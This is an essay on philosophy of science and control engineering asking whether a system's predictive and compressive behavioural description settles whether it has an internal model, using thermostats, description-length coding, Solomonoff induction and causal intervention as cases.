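# Whether prediction and data compression are enough to judge that a system has an internal model of its environment

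## The thermostat dispute and the argument from prediction

An internal model is a part or state of a system that stands for something in the system's environment. Control engineers, psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers (who usually call it a "world model") all use the idea, mostly to explain how a system acts well. For example, they might say that a driver slows before a bend because something in the driver's head stands for the road ahead. People disagree about how much a part has to do before it stands for anything, and about what evidence would settle a particular case. Some think an observer has to look inside the system. Others think that behaviour is enough. They argue that science only predicts observations and describes them compactly, so whichever account best predicts and compresses what a system does already settles what the system contains.

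The room thermostat is a useful small case because its workings are well understood, so people who disagree about whether it contains a model can hardly be disagreeing about how it works. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that the mind is a kind of computation, flatly claims that a thermostat has a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". Richard Kennaway, a computer scientist at the University of East Anglia, argued in May 2009 that a thermostat has no such model, and the online discussion that followed produced most of the positions people still take.

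### How a simple controller works

A controller is a system that acts to keep some quantity near a set value, which engineers call the reference. A disturbance is an outside influence that would move the quantity if the controller did nothing. The controller's input is its reading of the quantity, and its output is the action it takes. Its behaviour here means the pattern of outputs it gives to inputs over time. A controller must also draw on a source of energy to act. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) illustrates this restriction with a nail, which can hold something in place against a force but draws on no source of energy to do so, and nobody counts it as a control system.

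A thermostat's input is the temperature at its sensor, its reference is the dial setting, and its output switches or adjusts the heating. Night air and sunshine through a window are disturbances. A car's cruise control takes the measured speed as its input and moves the throttle, and its disturbances include hills and headwinds.

The thermostat's only input is the reading at its sensor. Suppose it turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, the temperature outdoors is 10 degrees, and a candle beside the thermostat keeps it 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat will still keep its sensor between 20 and 21 degrees, but the rest of the room will cool to between 15 and 16.

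That device is an on-off controller. The control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray that MIT hosts online describes the drawback of the type: a small change in the error (the reference minus the measured value) throws the output from one extreme to the other, so the temperature tends to oscillate. Proportional control avoids this by making the output proportional to the error. Kennaway's example of a proportional controller takes two equations, one for the device and one for its surroundings:

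o = c(r − p)

dp/dt = k·o + d

Here p is the input, r the reference, o the output and d the disturbance. The constant c, the gain, fixes how strongly the device responds to an error, and k fixes how strongly the output acts on the room. Take temperatures in degrees and time in hours, and let k = 1, c = 4, r = 20 and d = −2. One unit of output then warms the room by one degree an hour, and the cold outside cools it by two degrees an hour. (A real room loses heat more slowly as it cools, which the equations ignore.)

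Substituting the device's equation into the room's gives dp/dt = 4(20 − p) − 2. The temperature stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, at p = 19.5, where the output is 4 × 0.5 = 2. In general, the resting temperature is p = r + d/(kc). If the room is at 20 when the cold sets in, it falls to about 19.7 after a quarter of an hour and 19.5 after an hour. With no controller, it would have fallen to 18 in that hour and kept falling.

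The heating ends up supplying exactly the two degrees an hour that the cold takes away, although the device has no sensor for the cold and receives only the half-degree error. That error persists because, as Åström and Murray explain, a proportional controller produces output only when the error is non-zero, and this room needs a steady output of 2. Doubling the gain to 8 halves the error. An integrating controller, whose output builds up for as long as an error lasts, removes it entirely if the system settles.

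Kennaway simulated an integrating controller whose reference stayed at zero while a smooth random disturbance pushed on the controlled quantity for 1,000 seconds. The output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, which the controller did not sense, and 0.002 with the controller's input, which was the only thing driving the output. Someone who had only the records of output and disturbance could summarize them in one line (the output is the disturbance with its sign reversed) and would probably guess, wrongly, that the controller was measuring the disturbance and responding to it.

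### What Kennaway claimed

In 2009, Kennaway argued against the assumption that a controller *must* contain a model of the process it controls, use that model to work out which actions will have the desired effect, and measure or forecast disturbances. He thought almost everyone makes this assumption on first meeting control systems. He did not deny that engineers can build controllers this way, but he argued that the task does not require it, and that ordinary thermostats and cruise controls prove this. They contain no model, make no predictions, and hold no information about what is disturbing them. When a downhill stretch is too steep for a cruise control to hold the set speed, it keeps applying the same rule, and nothing in it registers the failure.

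On his account, the model is in the thermostat's designer. The designer has to know that the heating should come on when the room is too cold, not when it is too hot, and has to choose a heater with enough power. The finished device acts in accordance with these facts without containing any statement of them.

Kennaway took his sense of "model" from model-based control, a branch of engineering in which the controller contains a description of the process. A model here is a set of signals inside the controller that relate to one another in the same way as the corresponding properties of the world outside. A Smith predictor, a controller for processes with long delays, has a model because it runs a simulation of the process alongside the real one. Kennaway agreed that this device contains a model. The proportional rule has no comparable part.

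Kennaway had also written a simulation of a six-legged walking robot with 44 proportional controllers. The robot crosses uneven ground, stays up in a simulated wind and finds its way to food by comparing the scent at its two antennae. Nothing in its control program represents the wind or the shape of the terrain. The program does contain the lengths of the robot's limbs, which it uses to calculate where the feet are, and Kennaway was willing to call that a limited model of the robot itself. People who watched the robot walk around the side of a hill tended to think it had planned the route.

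He has support on the narrow engineering point. Robotics lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh say that a major advantage of feedback is that, at least in theory, it needs no model of the process, and they give the thermostat as the example. Åström and Murray qualify this slightly. Their general description of a modern controller includes computing corrective actions from a model of how the system responds to inputs. They also point out that a good thermostat "does a bit of anticipation" by shutting the heating off before the error changes sign, because heaters and sensors lag.

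The PID controller bears on the claim about prediction. According to the textbook, PID controllers solve more than 95 per cent of industrial control problems. They add together a proportional term, an integral term and a derivative term. The derivative term uses the error's current rate of change to extend the error in a straight line a short way into the future, and the textbook calls this a prediction. Kennaway counted PID controllers among those without models. Extending a straight line through the last two readings may be too simple to count as prediction, but that objection requires a standard for how sophisticated a prediction must be. Many PID controllers omit the derivative term, and the purely proportional rule has none, so the problem doesn't affect Kennaway's basic example.

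Some controllers, by contrast, obviously depend on a model. A feedforward controller measures a disturbance and acts to cancel it before it has any effect. At that point there is no error the controller could use to tell whether it is doing too much or too little. Åström and Murray explain that feedforward therefore needs a good model of the process, because without one the correction may be the wrong size or come at the wrong time.

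### The replies

Other participants first complained that Kennaway had denied the presence of something without making clear what it was. One asked what a person who accepted the denial would expect to see that a person who rejected it would not. As a point about definitions this was a bit unfair, since his essay did include a definition, but the critics soon used that definition to argue against him. The state of a thermostat's thermometer corresponds to the temperature of the room, so they asked why it was not a model with a single signal in it.

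Kennaway replied that the curve of a bimetallic strip (two bonded metals that bend as they warm) can be called a one-variable model of the temperature, but that a thermometer has the same model and controls nothing. The thermostat is a controller because it switches on below one temperature and off above another, and this rule corresponds to nothing in the room. This is a good account of what explains control, but a weaker defence of the claim that the device has *no* model, because Kennaway concedes a very small one and then argues that it explains little. One critic accepted the small model and proposed that a controller has a model whenever knowing its state shortens a description of its environment.

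A participant who sided with Kennaway also answered the demand for a difference in expectations, saying that someone who accepts the denial stops expecting to find a computer inside every mechanism with complicated behavior. The participant compared "model" with "random access memory", arguing that a determined philosopher could blur that term too, but a competent engineer could still look inside a machine and report whether it had any.

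A more radical reply was that any property someone finds in a system is a property of their interpretation of it, and that under a suitable interpretation even a rock is a model of the universe, though a useless one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensory input arrives. They say explicitly that the observer imposes the model from outside, and that the model may be trivial. The reply shows that being interpretable as a model is far too weak a test for Kennaway's purposes, but it gives no reason to doubt that a better one exists. The Smith predictor suggests that one does, since both sides of the 2009 discussion could see that it had something the simple thermostat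 lacked.

Several critics also said that the device carries its designer's knowledge. The proportional controller, for example, works only if the product kc is positive. If the same thermostat is wired to a cooler, so that k = −1, every error produces an action that makes the error larger. The sign of c therefore matches whether the equipment heats or cools the room, and the size of c matches, more roughly, how fast the room responds. One critic added that every control system includes a model, but that for simple processes the engineer is the part of the system that does the modelling, and leaves once the tuning is finished.

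Kennaway accepted this history but denied that it bears on what the device contains. Once installed, the device works by means of what the designer put into it, and how the designer arrived at that makes no difference. A hammer suits nails because somebody understood nails, but nobody calls a hammer a model of a nail. He thought that saying a thermostat has an "implicit model" amounted to saying it has no model. That seems to dismiss the term too quickly. As another participant pointed out, an engineer repairing somebody else's faulty controller may find it useful to ask what assumptions about the world its design depends on, and where they are false. The design of a cruise control that fails on steep descents depends on the assumption that closing the throttle will slow the car enough. Describing the fault this way helps with the repair, but it leaves open whether the assumption is anywhere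 in the cruise control or only in the engineer's description of it.

### A model of the system and a model in it

Much of the 2009 exchange confused a model of the thermostat with a model inside the thermostat. Kennaway's equation, o = c(r − p), is a model of the thermostat that he writes on paper and uses to work out what the thermostat will do. An internal model of the room would be somewhere in the thermostat and would stand for the room. Kennaway himself said that the equation is his model of the controller, not the controller's model of anything.

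An observer's ability to predict a system and the system's having an internal model can each occur without the other. A proportional controller's equation describes it perfectly, but nobody would infer from this that the controller contains a description of its own. A person can have a detailed mental map of a city even though a stranger watching them walk to work has no idea what they will do at the next corner. The two are easy to confuse because an observer's description may itself use words such as "expects" or "takes the room to be cold". Describing a device in those words doesn't seem to settle whether anything in it corresponds to them.

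A behavioural model is an observer's account of which outputs a system gives to which inputs, and it doesn't describe the system's inner workings. "The output is four times the amount by which the reading falls short of 20" is a complete behavioural model of the controller above. Everyone agrees that behavioural models are useful, but there is disagreement about whether the best behavioural model of a system is enough to judge whether the system contains an internal model.

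### The argument from prediction

One argument would justify that step. The reconstruction below combines points that people make separately and does not quote Kennaway's critics or anyone else.

1. Science aims only to predict observations and to compress them.
2. To say that a system has an internal model therefore means nothing beyond what the statement contributes to prediction and compression.
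3. The relevant observations are observations of the system's behaviour.
4. So the behavioural model that best predicts and compresses the behaviour settles whether the system has an internal model.

The view of science in the opening premise appeals to people because rivals can check predictions in public. They may disagree about what exists and still agree on whether the needle moved where the theory predicted. The compression requirement rules out theories that "predict" their data by listing them. To compress data is to describe them in fewer bits than a plain listing takes. The usual measure is description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a theory plus the number needed to state the data with the theory's help. Suppose we record 1,000 readings from the proportional controller, together with its outputs, and write each output in ten bits. A plain listing of the outputs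 takes 10,000 bits. The rule o = 4(20 − p) might take 200 bits, and since the rule and the readings together determine every output, the total for the outputs is 200. Adding that the thermostat *wants* the room to be warm makes the theory longer without shortening the description of the data. The measure tends to appeal to people tired of long arguments about what a device wants, because it settles them quickly.

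The argument then moves from prediction to meaning by relying on an old and often healthy suspicion of disputes in which both sides expect the same things to happen. The critic who asked what he should anticipate differently was acting on this suspicion. So was another participant, who remarked that two of the disputants disagreed only about how to use a word, and not about any event in the design or working of a thermostat. This suspicion can lead people to conclude that the word "model" means nothing if it makes no difference to what anyone expects.

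*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) is fairly close to this part of the argument, although it does not rely on a claim about the aims of science. In that paper, "the regulator contains a model" means that the regulator and its world share information, and a gain in compressibility measures how well the regulation works. The paper does not claim that the regulator contains a working replica of anything. For comparison, it describes an older, stricter standard, under which a simple on-off thermostat lacks the internal model that exact regulation would need.

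One reason to restrict the observations to behaviour is that behaviour is often all that can be observed, as with a stranger or a wild animal, and people attribute beliefs and expectations in those cases with some success. Engineering practice offers another reason. Åström and Murray describe control as relying on models of inputs and outputs, and the same control law can run in very different hardware. The 1958 Chrysler cruise control sensed speed with a centrifugal governor, whose weights swing outward as a shaft turns faster, and took its reference speed from the setting of a spring, where a later car would use a microprocessor. Kennaway remarked that a handful of analogue components per joint could replace the computer in his robot. If the hardware can change this much while the behaviour stays the same, the internals may seem irrelevant. Some participants in the discussion went further,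 pointing out that for certain control problems a simple linear controller is mathematically equivalent to one that reasons by Bayesian probability, and asking what could justify crediting only one of them with a model. Kennaway, however, did not restrict himself to behaviour. He thought that whether an automatic anti-aircraft gun contains a model is an empirical question, to be answered by looking at how the gun works.

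The conclusion appeals to people because it offers a procedure for settling the dispute. One collects the system's behaviour, compares the candidate accounts by how well they predict and compress it, and uses the best account to decide whether the system has a model. For the proportional controller, the best account is presumably o = 4(20 − p), which has a term for the sensor reading, p, but none for the weather or the heater's power. Deciding whether this formula contains a model still takes some interpretation. Someone who takes p to stand for the room's temperature will find a one-variable model in it, while Kennaway would find a rule.

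## Whether science aims at anything beyond prediction and compression

The argument from prediction starts from the claim that science as a whole aims only to predict observations and compress them. Information theory shows that these two aims are nearly the same, even though forecasting tomorrow's weather and shrinking a computer file look like different jobs. Much of the view's appeal comes from this result.

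### How a forecast becomes a code

A code gives each possible outcome its own string of bits. Suppose an observer records each day's weather as dry, drizzle, heavy rain or snow, and gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. She can write dry as 0, drizzle as 10, heavy rain as 110 and snow as 111. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so a reader can divide a long run of bits into days without separators. An outcome with probability p gets a string of −log2 p bits, which is one bit for 1/2, two for 1/4 and three for 1/8.

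A code in which no codeword begins another can have only a limited number of short codewords. Kraft's inequality requires that the values of 2^(−L), where L is the length of each codeword, add up to at most 1. In the weather code they add up to exactly 1, so the observer could shorten the codeword for snow only by lengthening another. Probabilities also have to add up to 1. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain that any set of probabilities therefore yields a code in which an outcome with probability p takes −log2 p bits, to within one bit, and that the lengths in any such code correspond to a set of probabilities. The extra bit hardly matters for a long record, because one can code the whole record as a single outcome and round only once. Engineers can even turn a language model, which forecasts the next word of a text, into a file compressor.

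Suppose a record covers 100 days, 90 of them dry and 10 wet. A forecaster who gives each outcome a probability of one half every day needs 100 bits to encode the record, the same as a plain listing. A forecaster who always gives dry a probability of 0.9 needs 0.152 bits for each dry day and 3.32 bits for each wet one, about 46.9 bits in total. One who always gives *wet* a probability of 0.9 needs about 300 bits. One who gives wet a probability of zero has no codeword for a wet day, so the encoding fails on the first one.

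The number of bits therefore works as a score for forecasts, and it handles vague ones sensibly. Daniel Burfoot's draft book *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) tells of a physicist, Sophie, who predicts that a ball will land two seconds after its launch. A self-styled shaman in her class predicts a time between 1 and 30 seconds. The ball lands after 2.134 seconds, and the shaman claims victory because only his prediction was strictly correct. Sophie responds by treating both predictions as probability distributions. Hers is a bell curve around two seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the shaman's is spread evenly over his interval, Sophie's gives the actual result about 35 times as much probability as his, so she needs about five fewer bits to encode it.

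### Description length and overfitting

The 46.9 bits don't include the forecaster's probability of 0.9, which anyone decoding the record needs to know. There could have been any number of wet days from 0 to 100, so specifying the probability means picking one of 101 possibilities. That takes about 6.7 bits, for a total description length of about 53.6 bits.

Counting the bits needed to state the theory guards against overfitting, or fitting a theory to accidents in the data that will not recur. Suppose the record starts on a Monday, and the wet days were two Mondays, a Tuesday, three Wednesdays, a Friday, two Saturdays and a Sunday. A forecaster who uses a separate probability for each weekday can code the record in 43.0 bits, which is less than 46.9. But she also has to state seven figures at about four bits each, which brings her total to 70.5. If the day of the week makes no difference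 to the rain, her theory will also do badly on the next hundred days, since it gives rain on a Thursday a probability of zero and the first wet Thursday will refute it.

A forecaster can also learn the probability of rain from the record as it grows. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace sets the probability at (w + 1)/(n + 2) after n days of which w were wet. It starts at one half and moves towards one in ten. With this rule the whole record takes 50.6 bits to encode, whatever order the wet days come in. The forecaster never has to state the probability, because a reader who has decoded the days so far can work out the next forecast.

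| Forecaster | Bits to state the figures | Bits for the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half every day | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Dry 0.9 every day | 6.7 | 46.9 | 53.6 |
| A figure for each weekday | 27.5 | 43.0 | 70.5 |
| Laplace's rule | 0 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

(Each forecaster also needs some bits to state the kind of rule in use, which the table leaves out.)

Information theorists call the learning forecaster's method a prequential code, and they call its excess over the best fixed figure, here 3.7 bits, its regret. The regret is roughly the number of bits added by having to learn. Yang and colleagues tested whether regret is related to performance on new data. They trained image-recognition networks on two standard collections of labelled pictures and computed the regret from the training data alone. It tracked the gap between the networks' errors on new pictures and on the training pictures,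 with correlations above 0.9. The evidence comes from one kind of task, but it is what someone who equates good compression with good prediction would expect.

### The case made by Solomonoff, Rissanen and Burfoot

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff extended the learning forecaster from rates of rain to every pattern that a computer program could generate. Each program serves as a theory. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a record x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

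P(x) = the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that print x

Short programs dominate this sum. *Reality as simplicity* (Ruffini, 2009) gives the resulting approximation, P(x) ≈ 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. More compressible records are therefore more probable. To predict what comes next, one compares the possible continuations of the record so far and favours those that give the extended record a high probability.

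*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) derives a limit on how much worse Solomonoff's scheme can do than any theory it gives weight to. Suppose the scheme gives a theory weight w, and the theory gives the record probability m. The scheme's own probability for the record is a sum that includes the term w × m, so it is at least w × m. Taking logarithms, the scheme needs at most −log2 w more bits than the theory to encode the record, however long the record grows. If the theory takes 200 bits to state and has a weight of 2^(−200), the excess is at most 200 bits, which is negligible over a record of a million days. So a person who started out not knowing the right rule would do nearly as well as one who knew it all along, needing at most as many extra bits as it takes to state the rule.

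This result explains why some people think Solomonoff came close to solving the problem of induction. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that his framework also handles several old puzzles, including whether seeing a green leaf counts as evidence that all ravens are black.

Sterkenburg is more doubtful, because nobody can run the scheme. The problem goes back to an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, we can construct a record in which each outcome is one that the method gave a probability of one half or less. A program can generate this record by running the method and picking such an outcome at each step. The method needs at least one bit to encode each outcome and never does better than guessing, so no computable method can learn all computable patterns. Solomonoff,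 and later Leonid Levin, tried to avoid the problem by admitting predictors that a computer can only approximate, but Sterkenburg shows that a generalized version of Putnam's argument applies to these too. "Whatever account best predicts and compresses" therefore describes an ideal that no general procedure is sure to find, though science may still *aim* at prediction and compression.

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed a more practical method, the minimum description length principle. A researcher chooses a family of theories and then picks the member with the shortest total description, as in the weather example. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the early form of the method derived the code for the data from the theory's probabilities but had no clear guidelines for designing a code for the theories themselves. Later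 versions use universal codes, such as the prequential code, and can avoid stating the theory's figures.

Burfoot applies the idea to science most directly. He thinks a theory's value depends entirely on how well it predicts the phenomenon it covers. In his Compression Rate Method, researchers share a large database about some phenomenon, and each turns a theory into a program that compresses the database. The score is the size of the compressed data plus the size of the program, and the lowest score wins. He illustrates this with a story in which Sophie has 8.7 × 10^11 bits of measurements from an apparatus that an explosion destroyed, so she cannot test her theory on new data. Her program compresses the measurements to 3.3 × 10^9 bits. A rival's program compresses them to 2.1 × 10^9 bits, and a journal accepts his theory as better until Sophie notices that his program is 6.7 × 10^9 bits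 long. His total is 8.8 × 10^9 bits, and her program is negligibly small, so her score is lower.

Burfoot argues that programming skill alone cannot win this contest. He relies on a theorem that no lossless compressor, meaning one that allows exact recovery of the data, can average fewer than N bits over all possible strings of N bits. It can shorten some strings only by lengthening others, so good compression requires true, or at least useful, assumptions about where the data came from. The PNG image format, for example, typically saves 40 to 50 per cent because neighbouring points in real photographs tend to have similar brightness, which is a fact about the visible world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly proposed compression as a test of whether a pattern is real.

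A sympathetic review, *Science as Compression* (2016), found that Burfoot's method gives mostly the same verdicts as ordinary testing and that he exaggerates its benefits. The reviewer worried about stock-market data in which events like the dot-com bubble appear to happen once every two decades, when history books suggest a rate closer to once a century. A short description of such an unrepresentative record will also be unrepresentative. The reviewer also found it odd to insist on lossless compression, since scientists usually discard noise. Most of the 53.6 bits in the weather example do encode which particular days were wet, which climatologists wouldn't consider a discovery. But the same noise has to be encoded under every competing theory, so it shouldn't much affect their ranking.

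### Theories that make the same predictions

Two theories can agree about every observation and disagree about what exists. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and David Bohm's interpretation predict the same results for practically every measurement anyone knows how to make. In the first, the universe constantly branches, while Bohm's has a single world in which particles always have definite positions. Many physicists care which of these is true, and they would have no scientific reason to if science aimed only at prediction.

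One reply is that compression can decide between theories that predict the observations equally well. Burfoot compares the theory that general relativity holds everywhere with the theory that it holds everywhere except in the Alpha Centauri system. Nobody can currently test the exception, but it makes the theory longer without improving any prediction, so he drops it. This works well against gratuitous additions, but less well for quantum mechanics, where people also disagree about which interpretation is simpler.

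Bas van Fraassen, who calls his position constructive empiricism, accepts the objection's premise but denies that it is a problem. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A physicist can therefore rely completely on the theory of electrons while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist. Which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true is a reasonable question, but on this view science does not aim to answer it.

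Constructive empiricism is probably the best-developed defence of something like premise 1, but it does little to support the rest of the argument about thermostats. Van Fraassen counted simplicity as a practical reason to use a theory, not a reason to believe it, so he gave compression a lower status than Solomonoff did. More importantly, he read theories literally, so he held that a statement about electrons is true or false whether or not science aims to find out which. Step 2 of the argument from prediction is an inference from the aims of science to what a statement *means*, which a constructive empiricist has no reason to accept. Van Fraassen also counted as observable whatever a person could perceive unaided in the right circumstances, which would include most of the inside of a thermostat.

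Another objection is that rival theories with the same predictions may lead scientists to different next steps. A physicist who thinks the universe branches may look for a successor theory in a different place from one who thinks it doesn't. Defenders of the view can answer that a guess about which research will succeed is itself a prediction. That is true, but it is the physicist's prediction and does not follow from the theory, so the theory seems to have a use beyond its own predictions.

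### The choice of language

Description length depends on the language of the description. Burfoot admits that two people might legitimately disagree about which of two theories is more complex. The standard reply is a theorem, which Ruffini states for Kolmogorov complexity. If U is a universal computer (one that can imitate any other) and A is any computer, then for every record x

K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c

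where c is the length of the program that makes U imitate A. The constant c doesn't depend on x. When two theories differ in accuracy, this is usually enough. Suppose one saves a tenth of a bit per reading over the other. After a million readings it is 100,000 bits ahead, and a change of language that costs a few thousand bits will not reverse the result.

But the theorem doesn't help when the theories make identical predictions, because the gap between their description lengths never grows. Suppose one account of the proportional controller is the rule o = 4(20 − p), and another attributes to the device a desire for 20 degrees and a belief about the room, worded so that it implies the same outputs. The rule might take 200 bits and the attribution 260 in a language built around arithmetic, but the order might be reversed in a language with short words for beliefs and desires. No amount of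 data from the thermostat will change the 60-bit gap, and a constant of a few thousand bits is far larger.

Burfoot says that informal measures, such as the number of English words in a theory, work well enough, and that experiments can settle most of the remaining disputes. I expect working scientists would agree, but an experiment can settle a dispute only if the theories predict different results. Sterkenburg describes a widespread view among Bayesians that no starting point for learning is universal and that every choice of prior probabilities expresses an assumption. In Solomonoff's scheme, the programming language determines the weights and so acts as a prior. Anyone who uses compression to choose between two accounts of a thermostat that make the same predictions is therefore relying on such an assumption.

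### Explanation and the flagpole

Kennaway rejected premise 1 when a critic put it to him in 2009. He thought a theory must also describe the mechanism by which the world produces the observations, and that description length was no use for judging theories. Even Ruffini, who describes the goal of science as models that compress and predict, quotes a list of purposes for models that starts with prediction but also includes guiding further experiments and fostering understanding.

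Some of what people call understanding seems to come from compression. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a column in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that Newton's theory was barely more accurate than Ptolemy's astronomy, and that its advance was a single law covering orbits, falling apples and tides. (This skips over Kepler, whose tables were far more accurate than Ptolemy's, but the point about the single law stands.) As a modern example, the column describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The network predicted positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to produce the gravitational forces, the implied law was nonsense and changed from one subset of the data to another. This is a good reason not to equate success on one kind of prediction with finding the law. It is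 a weaker objection to the view that science aims at prediction and compression *together*, since a patchwork of special rules compresses badly and fails on predictions about forces.

The flagpole is a harder case. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger devised it as an objection to Carl Hempel's theory that explaining a fact means deriving it from laws and particular conditions. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun stands 30 degrees above the horizon. The pole's shadow will be 17.3 metres long. Anyone who knows the sun's angle can calculate the shadow from the height, or the height from the shadow, with the same equation:

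height = shadow × tan(angle)

Calculating the shadow's length from the pole's height and calculating the height from the shadow's length both give good predictions, but only the first is an explanation. The shadow is 17.3 metres long because the pole is 10 metres high, and the shadow has no effect on the pole's height.

Code lengths don't capture this difference. Suppose someone has measured many flagpoles and their shadows, and wants to record each pair. Coding the height and then the shadow given the height takes

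−log2 P(height) − log2 P(shadow given height)

bits. By the rules of probability, this equals the cost of coding the shadow first and then the height given the shadow. If the two orders express the same joint probabilities, the data cost exactly the same number of bits either way. One order might allow a shorter statement of the probabilities themselves, and that could sometimes hint at the direction of cause and effect, but nothing guarantees it.

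Van Fraassen replied that an explanation answers a particular person's question, and that whether the answer is good depends on what that person wants to know. In his example, a man builds a tower high enough for its shadow to fall on a certain terrace at sunset, and van Fraassen suggested that here the shadow does explain the height. The example is less convincing than it first appears, because the man's desire for a shadow of that length explains the height, and he had that desire before the tower existed.

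A better reply is that the two causal directions make different predictions about changes. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its end leaves the pole the same height. Someone who had the causal direction wrong would get the second experiment wrong. So the flagpole is an objection to prediction from passive observation, and it is an objection to prediction in general only if "prediction" excludes the results of experiments.

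### Predicting what happens when someone intervenes

The distinction matters particularly for controllers. Suppose an integrating controller keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter by running the heating hard on cold nights and not at all on mild ones, and a forecaster has only the records. The theory "The room is at 20 degrees, whatever the heating does" is very short and fits every night on record. Then someone switches the heating off on a night when an unheated room loses two degrees an hour. The theory still predicts 20 degrees, but after an hour the room is at 18.

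The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" operator to distinguish making something happen from observing it. In the records, the heating is off only on mild nights, so the probability that the room is at 20 degrees *given that* the heating is off is close to 1. If someone *makes* the heating go off on a cold night, the probability that the room stays at 20 is much lower. Records from undisturbed nights may not be enough to work out this second probability, however many there are.

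sbenthall's short post *prediction and capacity to represent* (2014) claimed that anyone who predicts an agent must be able to represent its internal structure. In the comments, Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, replied that prediction needs only a good statistical model, and that internal structure is a matter of causality. Kennaway answered that this holds only for someone who never interacts with the agent, because anyone who does is intervening and needs a causal model.

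A defender of premise 1 can agree with all of this and say that the results of interventions are data too. Once the records include some nights when people switched the heating off, "always 20 degrees" predicts badly, and a theory like dp/dt = k·o + d will give a shorter description of all the records. This seems to me a good reply, but a stored database may contain no relevant interventions, and then its shortest description can be wrong about what would happen if someone tried one. Sophie concedes something like this in Burfoot's story when she hopes that someone will rebuild the apparatus and accepts that standard scientific practice allows no decisive verdict until then.

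Another participant in the 2014 discussion pointed out that a causal model can state which inputs produce which outputs without describing the insides of the system. One commenter gave himself as an example. He knew that pressing the pedal makes the car go, and almost nothing his car did surprised him, but he had no causal model of the engine. Kennaway doubted this distinction. He couldn't see how a causal model of what happens when one interacts with a system could fail to be a model, accurate or not, of its internals. The driver seems to be a fairly clear counterexample, because he has no model of the engine at all, not even an inaccurate one. But he also said that he needs someone who knows the internal structure when an unusual problem comes up. A mechanic can predict what will happen if she disconnects a particular hose, which the driver's model doesn't cover.

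This creates a difficulty for the argument about thermostats, because its third premise restricts the relevant observations to the system's behaviour. To answer the flagpole objection, a defender of the first premise has to count the results of interventions as data. Opening a thermostat and cutting a wire is also an intervention, and what happens next is an observation. Someone who counts the result of flipping the switch but not the result of cutting the wire needs a reason, and the aims of science do not obviously provide one.

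### A strong thesis and a weak one

"Science only predicts and compresses" can mean two things. The strong thesis is that a scientific theory has no content or purpose beyond prediction and compression. The weak thesis is that scientists test theories by how well they predict and compress. On the weak thesis, a theory may describe unobservable things, mechanisms and causes, but scientists accept it for giving high probability to what people observe without too many adjustable parts.

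Most of the evidence for the view supports only the weak thesis. The link between probability and code length shows how to score a theory, and Solomonoff's guarantee concerns a method's long-run score. Burfoot says that the real goal of his method is to evaluate predictive power, and that the compression rate is a way to measure it. Kennaway rejected the strong thesis but insisted that a theory must fit future data that played no part in making it, so he accepted at least the weak thesis's claim about prediction.

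The argument about internal models needs the strong thesis because its second step concerns what a statement means. A doctor tests for a fever with a thermometer, but "the patient has a fever" is about the patient's body, not the thermometer. Similarly, someone could accept that prediction and compression are the only tests for whether a thermostat has an internal model, and still think the statement that it has one is about the thermostat's parts. Under the weak thesis, that person should still be able to name some observation that would count for or against the thermostat having a model, but they may look for it inside the case.

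## What counts as an internal model

The meaning of "internal model" determines what a person should look for inside the thermostat's case. Premise 2 of the argument from prediction implies that the term means nothing beyond what it contributes to prediction and compression. Most definitions that engineers and philosophers use seem to require more than that, though they differ a lot in how much more. Four cases help to compare these definitions. A thermometer shows the temperature but controls nothing. A thermostat controls the temperature with a simple rule. A footprint matches the shoe that made it but does nothing. A Smith predictor contains a simulation of the process it controls, so a definition that excludes it is probably wrong.

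### Mutual information

The definition closest in spirit to premise 2 came from a participant in the 2009 discussion who wrote as SilasBarta. On this proposal, a controller has a model of its environment if and only if the two share mutual information, which is the average number of bits someone saves in describing one thing by already knowing the other. For a controller C and an environment E,

I(C;E) = H(E) − H(E|C)

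Here H(E), the entropy of the environment, is the average number of bits needed to describe the environment's state. H(E|C) is the average number still needed by someone who knows the controller's state.

Suppose a room is equally likely to be at any of eight temperatures. Identifying the temperature takes 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. A sensor that shows only whether the room is in the colder or the warmer half leaves four possibilities, which take 2 bits to tell apart, so the sensor and the room share 3 − 2 = 1 bit of information. A thermometer that distinguishes all eight temperatures shares 3 bits with the room. If the first sensor shows the wrong half one time in ten, it shares about 0.53 bits with the room.

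The thermostat passes this test easily, because someone who has its sensor reading can describe the room's temperature as that reading plus a small correction. SilasBarta thought the definition also brought out what was true in Kennaway's essay, namely that a controller can work without sharing information with *all* of its environment, and that people overestimate how much shared information it needs.

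The measure also shows that Kennaway was wrong to claim that simple controllers hold no information about what is disturbing them. If the output and the disturbance in his simulation follow bell curves, their correlation of −0.999 amounts to about 4.5 bits of mutual information at any moment, so anyone who can see the output can estimate the disturbance very closely. The proportional controller also holds this information once the room has settled. In the earlier example, a reading of 19.5 means that the cold is taking away two degrees an hour.

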